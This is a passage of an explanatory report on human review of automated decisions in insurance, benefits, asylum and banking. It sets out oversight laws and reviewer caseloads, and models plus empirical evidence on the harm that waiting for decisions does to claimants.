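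Congress may end the pilot before such figures exist. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, but a Senate attempt to repeal it failed in July, 46 to 50. The temporary law that keeps it running expires on December 11, 2026. Without a change, the pilot is due to continue until the end of 2031.

### Laws that require a reviewer but no minimum time

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on how people oversee automated decisions. For "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits or scoring a person's credit, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and overrule it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

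These duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for most of the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company that relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

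California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision, and any software involved must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its tool is too simple to count as AI. The patients suing Cigna rely on an older part of the same statute, which they say already required a physician to decide.

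None of the three sets the number of reviewers, the minutes per case or the largest caseload a reviewer may have. A company could therefore hire a licensed and well-trained doctor, give her full authority to overrule the software, and send her 60,000 claims a month. A regulator could still argue that she lacked the "necessary support" under the AI Act, or that her signature was a token gesture under the GDPR, but it would have to prove this separately for each case. That can take years. In the Cigna lawsuit, the trial date is more than four years after the first report.

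Lawmakers set deadlines, as they have for gun checks and Medicare's private plans, but nothing sets a minimum time that a reviewer must spend on a case. If cases double and the company hires nobody, it can meet both the deadline and the signature requirement only by shortening reviews.

A legal minimum review time, such as five minutes per refusal, would be a crude way to close the gap. It would waste time on simple cases, and a reviewer could leave a file open while doing something else. Coinbase's contractors also showed that poorly trained reviewers can fail regardless of the target.

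It would be more useful to measure what reviewers catch. An insurer could add 200 refusals it knows to be wrong to the ordinary queue, stop them before they reach patients, and count how many the doctors overturn. If the doctors catch 160 in a quiet month and 90 in a busy one, they need more time. A regulator could also require insurers to publish reviewer hours alongside the number of refusals. Anyone could then calculate the average time spent on each refusal, which outsiders could do at Cigna only after someone leaked its internal records.

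## What waiting for a decision does to people

Giving reviewers more time for each case improves their decisions, but it lengthens the queue unless the organisation also hires more reviewers. A long wait can leave people without income or keep them out of work, and a correct decision at the end doesn't undo all of the harm.

Most measures of a decision system leave out how long people wait. An agency that decides 950 of 1,000 claims correctly is 95% accurate whether claimants hear back the next day or six months later. Error figures can also leave out automated holds, because when software stops an honest person's payment and a reviewer later releases it, the final decision is correct. California's unemployment agency stopped payments on 600,000 legitimate claims at the end of 2020. If each claimant waited four weeks, the delays would total 16.8 million days, and restoring the payments would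 still count as 600,000 correct decisions.

### Adding the wait to the deferral rule

The basic rule weighs the expected cost of an error, p × C, against the cost of a review, c. Now suppose that a benefit claim goes unpaid until a reviewer reaches it. Let p be the chance that the claim is fraudulent, w the cost to an honest claimant of each day without money, and D the number of days until the review. Then the agency should

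defer when p × C > c + (1 − p) × w × D, or equivalently when p > (c + w × D) / (C + w × D).

California's figures show how much the wait matters. The earlier estimates were $20 for a review and $17,400 for the loss on a fraudulent claim. The average benefit is $330 a week, or $47 a day. This example assumes that each day without the benefit does $20 of harm, an invented figure, and that reviewers always decide correctly.

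| Days until review | Hold the claim if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 3.4% |
| 60 | 6.6% |
| 180 | 17% |

At the 0.44% rate of impostors in California's identity checks, holding an average claim was worthwhile only if a reviewer could reach it in less than three days. Claims with much stronger signs of fraud would have been worth holding longer.

This rule counts only the wait of the person whose decision is held. The queueing models described earlier also count the delay to everyone further back in the queue, but they capture the harm only if the organisation bases the holding cost on how much waiting harms the claimant.

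A long backlog also changes whose claims the agency should hold. Suppose two claims each have a 5% chance of being fraudulent and the queue is 30 days. If a day's wait costs the first claimant $20, the threshold for holding a claim is 3.4%, so the agency should hold it. If the second claimant has no savings and a day's wait costs them $60, the threshold is 9.5%, so the agency should pay. But a fraudster can also claim to have no savings.

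The order of review also affects how much waiting costs claimants. Suppose claim A takes one hour to review and costs the claimant $4 for every hour of waiting, while claim B takes two hours and costs $6 per hour. Reviewing A first makes B wait an extra hour, which costs $6. Reviewing B first makes A wait two extra hours, which costs $8. Reviewers should therefore start with A, and in general with the case that has the highest waiting cost per hour of review.

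### Household spending when benefits came late

JPMorgan Chase's research institute tracked the spending of US households as they waited for unemployment benefits in 2020. It compared 19,708 households that lost their wages at about the same time but received their first benefit in late March, late April or late May. Relative to households still in work, their spending fell by about 2.25% for each additional week of delay. Those who waited longest cut spending by about 20%, while those who received benefits promptly showed no relative decline.

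If spending falls steadily as the weeks pass, doubling the wait more than doubles the total shortfall. A household that normally spends $1,500 a week, roughly the average in the bank's data, would spend about $340 less over a four-week wait and about $1,200 less over an eight-week wait. A constant cost per day, like the $20 above, therefore probably understates the harm of long waits.

The delays weren't randomly assigned, so households with late benefits may have differed in other ways. The measure of spending also included some transfers to other banks. But the sample probably understates the hardship, because it covered only bank customers with fairly steady earnings who received their benefits by direct deposit. At the time, states were using both automated checks and human adjudicators to work through an enormous backlog, and the study doesn't separate the delays that each caused.

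### Slow and fast disability examiners

The best causal evidence on the effects of waiting comes from Social Security Disability Insurance, a US program for people who can no longer work because of a long-term condition. Human examiners in state offices make the first decision. Applicants who earn more than a set monthly amount can lose their eligibility, so they have a strong reason not to work while they wait.

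*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2017) studied first decisions made in 2005. Within an office, applicants with similar conditions were assigned to examiners more or less at random. Examiners took about three months on average, but slow ones (90th percentile) took 1.9 months longer than fast ones (10th percentile). Slow and fast examiners approved about the same share of applicants, so if the slow examiners' applicants later did worse, the extra waiting was the likely reason.

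Among people approved at the first decision, each extra month of waiting reduced later employment by 0.39 percentage points and annual earnings by $126, or 8.6%. The effect on employment lasted at least six years after the application. These people could have tried working without losing their benefits, because the program allows a trial period.

A further test supports this explanation. Benefits and the trial period can't begin until five months after the disability starts, so a delay within those five months shouldn't change anyone's plans. The researchers found no significant effect for people who got a decision within that time. For those who got one later, each extra month of waiting reduced employment by 0.46 points.

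Among all applicants, including those refused at first, each month of waiting reduced employment by 0.31 percentage points. The average applicant waited 13.5 months for a final decision, because many appealed. Autor and colleagues calculate that waiting reduced employment by 4.2 points in the short run and 1.6 points in the long run. That was more than half of the program's total effect on employment, since everyone has to wait but only some people receive benefits.

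The monthly estimates are more certain than the totals, because the time examiners took differed by a couple of months, while the totals are calculated as if each of 13.5 months did the same damage. The effect of having a slow examiner rather than a fast one is also modest, at about seven fewer people in work for every 1,000 approved. But the study measured only jobs and earnings, so any debt or distress during the wait would add to the harm.

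### Asylum seekers in Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark

In *When lives are put on hold*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence (2016) studied refugees who applied for asylum in Switzerland between 1994 and 2004, when officials made the decisions. The refugees waited an average of 665 days, according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Lives on Hold*. During that time they lived in temporary housing on minimal support, with limits on their right to work.

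The researchers compared refugees who arrived in the same week and were alike in origin, religion, age, gender and assigned region, but waited different lengths of time for a decision. An extra year of waiting reduced later employment by 4 to 5 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. This design is less reliable than random assignment to examiners, because officials may have taken longer over applicants who differed in ways the records don't show.

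The effect was similar for men and women and for people from different regions. Hainmueller and colleagues take this as a sign that waiting discourages people, because a loss of skills should hurt some groups more than others. Evidence from Sweden points to a simpler cause.

Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist (2022), in *Limbo or Leverage?*, used a sudden rise in applications in 2014 to study waiting and work. Decisions had long taken around 180 days, but the wait more than doubled within a few months. People who applied slightly later therefore waited much longer than similar people who applied earlier. Of the three main studies on this subject, this one has the clearest link to an overloaded agency, because the extra applications caused the delay.

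Each extra month of waiting for a decision reduced a refugee's total earnings over the first four years by 2.3%. Over seven years, the loss was about €755 per extra month. Waits rose by about six months during the study period, which implies a loss of roughly €4,500 per refugee over seven years.

Åslund and colleagues found no lasting harm from the waiting itself among refugees in Sweden. One year after their own decisions, refugees who had waited longer did slightly better than those who had waited less, and the researchers found no sign of worse mental or physical health. This is a fairer test of the harm from waiting than comparing people by the time since they applied. If two people apply on the same day, and one gets asylum after six months and the other after twelve, then two years after applying the first has had 18 months as a recognised refugee and the second only 12, so the first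 will usually earn more.

Sweden let asylum seekers work and choose where to live, and offered some of them language lessons. Few had jobs, but they could begin to settle. *An estimate of the effect of waiting time* reports that in Denmark, delay alone lowered employment by about 3 percentage points per year of waiting. The Swiss results might therefore reflect restrictions on people while they waited as much as the length of the wait. Either way, refugees would have earned more with a faster decision.

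### Deaths and bankruptcies during disability appeals

Americans who appeal a denial of disability benefits have often waited years. Those who applied in fiscal 2015 waited a median of 839 days from application to the end of the appeal, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020). Between fiscal 2008 and 2019, GAO counted 109,725 people who died before receiving a final decision, or about 1.2% of appeals. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy while they waited.

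These figures don't show how many deaths or bankruptcies the delay caused, because GAO had no information on causes of death and did not try to find out why people went bankrupt. People who apply for disability benefits are sicker than average, and more of them will die during a longer wait even if waiting harms nobody. At the 2018 death rate among people waiting, 0.72% a year, about 720 of every 100,000 people would die during a one-year wait, and about twice as many during a two-year wait.

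The delay may not have caused all the bankruptcies among waiting applicants, since another 45,000 applicants went bankrupt before they applied and 90,000 after the final decision. But 44.6% of those who went bankrupt while waiting, around 21,000 people, later won their benefits. Researchers could compare applicants who had slow examiners with those who had fast ones, as they have done for employment, to estimate how many of these bankruptcies the delay caused.

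*Testimony by Martin O'Malley*, given when he was head of the Social Security Administration, estimates that about 30,000 people died in 2023 while waiting for a decision. This more recent figure looks much worse than GAO's, but it includes people still waiting for their first decision, whom GAO left out.

### Shorter waits with fewer staff

Waits have since fallen, even though the agency has lost many employees. The Social Security Administration gives these figures for the first seven months of each fiscal year, from October to April:

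| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days to a first decision | 230 | 232 | 195 |
| Average days to a hearing decision | 357 | 285 | 266 |
| First decisions pending | 1.25 million | 1.00 million | 853,000 |

Full-time permanent staff fell by 15%, from 56,645 in fiscal 2024 to 48,430 by April 2026. The agency's count doesn't include the state-employed examiners who make first decisions, so the drop doesn't show that examiners became much faster. Disability claims are also falling, according to *Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026). A shorter queue is good news if fewer people need help, but much less so if people have given up applying.

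The agency's own judges decide appeals at hearings, so staffing there is easier to link to the backlog. The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* lists 414,000 requests for a hearing and 395,000 completed cases, a load of about 1.05 requests per completed case. The agency lost 13% of its judges in the year to January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* by CBPP, a policy research group critical of the cuts. By February, nearly 344,000 people were waiting for a hearing.

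At the 2025 pace, judges would need about 318 days to clear that backlog, longer than the current average wait of 266 days. The average counts only people who have already received decisions, so it can keep falling for a while as the queue grows.

First decisions may be slowing down again too. In October 2026 the agency announced that first decisions had taken 40 days less in fiscal 2026 than in 2024 (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). But 911,000 were still pending, up from 853,000 in April if the agency counted both the same way.

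### Frozen bank accounts and suspended profiles

People made the disability and asylum decisions from start to finish. In banking and social media, the wait often starts when software freezes an account, and a bank customer may learn of the freeze only when a card stops working.

In a 2022 order against Wells Fargo, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that a faulty automated filter for suspicious deposits had led the bank to freeze more than a million accounts. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The bureau said the bank could have taken other steps without harming customers. For example, holding only the suspicious deposit would let the customer pay rent from the rest.

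The same year, US regulators fined Bank of America $225 million for mishandling prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. They found that the bank had frozen accounts with a faulty fraud filter and given people little help when there was no fraud. These findings mainly concern the filter and poor procedures, so they don't establish that a shortage of reviewers caused the freezes. More reviewers could have shortened the freezes, but a better filter would have prevented many of them.

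Regulators have given less attention to wrongly suspended social media accounts. In July 2025 the BBC reported on people whom Instagram had banned after they were falsely accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after journalists asked about them. These cases suggest that the ordinary appeal process had failed these users, though they can't show how often such mistakes happen. A suspension can also cut a small business off from its customers, and the business doesn't recover the lost sales when its account is restored.

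### Who waits longest

Average waiting times hide how unevenly automated holds affect people. Suppose a bank wrongly flags 1% of honest customers in one group and 4% in another, and each flagged customer waits 30 days. The average wait is 0.3 days in the first group and 1.2 days in the second. Both averages look trivial, but people in the second group are four times as likely to wait 30 days.

There is little direct evidence on whether false flags differ by group. GAO found that waits for disability appeals didn't vary meaningfully by age, sex or education, but it couldn't compare racial groups because the agency doesn't record race. Black and Latino workers who lose their jobs are less likely than white workers to receive unemployment benefits, according to Equitable Growth's *Research on race and consumption shows why racial disparities in Unemployment Insurance*. That gap could also reflect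 who applies and who qualifies, so it is weak evidence about false flags.

The racial disparity in IRS audits comes closer to measuring the delays that false flags cause, because an audit can hold up a refund, but some of those audits found real errors. To measure these delays properly, an agency would need to publish, for each group, how many flagged people it later cleared and how long they had waited.

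A person's circumstances can matter as much as the flag. People without a fixed address are more likely to miss a letter asking for documents, and people without savings, who are often the same people, will run out of money sooner.

### Paying people, or letting them work, while they wait

With provisional payment, an agency pays a doubtful claim each week until someone reviews it. This risks much less than approving the claim outright, because the agency can stop as soon as it finds fraud. In the California example, a week's payment to a fraudster loses $330 if the state never recovers it, while a week without payment costs an honest claimant $140. Paying is better when

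p × $330 < (1 − p) × $140,

which is true when the chance of fraud is below about 30%. If a day's wait does $40 of harm instead of $20, the limit rises to 46%.

This would strongly support paying people undergoing California's identity checks, where impostors were rare. The argument for paying is less clear for the claims the state stopped in December 2020, because up to 45% of them may have been fraudulent.

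Provisional payment has two main risks. Honest people who turn out to be ineligible may have to repay money they have already spent, and fraudsters will apply more often once they know the agency pays before it decides. Limiting the payments to the current week's benefit, with no lump sum for earlier weeks, would make fraud less attractive.

When the main harm of waiting is lost work, an agency can let people work in the meantime. Sweden already did this for asylum seekers. Autor and colleagues suggest that letting disability applicants work more while they wait may raise long-term employment more than relaxing the rules after approval. But applicants have to show that they can't do substantial work, so a job during the wait could count against them unless the law changed.

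### Putting urgent cases first

The Social Security Administration prioritizes some disability appeals, such as those of people who are terminally ill or can't afford food or housing. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2022) found that appeals already marked as urgent when they reached a hearing office took a median of 201 days, compared with 469 for other appeals. The comparison doesn't adjust for case complexity, but once staff marked a waiting case as urgent, they usually assigned it to a caseworker within a week.

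This kind of priority adds little to other applicants' waits if few people receive it. About 6% of appeals were urgent. If each saved 268 days and all cases took equally long to review, everyone else would wait about 17 days longer on average. If half of all appeals had priority, each urgent case would save far less time.

The agency missed many people who should have qualified for faster handling. Only 28.5% of appeals marked for homelessness also had the separate urgent flag that speeds up a case, although officials said most of them should qualify. Staff at three of the five offices GAO interviewed said claimants had to document their dire need. The agency's policy doesn't require this, and homeless people may find it especially hard to do.

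### Deadlines and compensation

A time limit protects people only if something useful happens when it passes, such as an automatic provisional payment. A target without a penalty can make the longest waits worse. If managers must finish 87% of cases within 21 days, a case on day 22 has already missed the target, so they can improve their score by working on newer cases instead. Also publishing how long the slowest 5% of cases take would make these delays harder to hide.

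Agencies could also compensate people for late decisions. US disability insurance can pay up to 17 months of back benefits, but Autor and colleagues note that it adds no interest. If the program owed someone $1,500 a month and paid a full year's benefits at the end, interest at 5% would come to about $450. Borrowing the same money on a credit card at 25% would cost about $2,250. Interest at a normal rate would therefore cover only part of the loss, and no payment can restore a job that someone could have found two years earlier.

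If compensation came out of the budget that pays examiners, a long backlog would leave less money for hiring and could make the next year's waits longer. The researchers in Chipman (2016) estimated that cutting asylum waits in Switzerland by 10%, or about 60 days, would have saved the government around $5.6 million a year. They recommended spending money on more caseworkers, which would shorten the wait for everyone.
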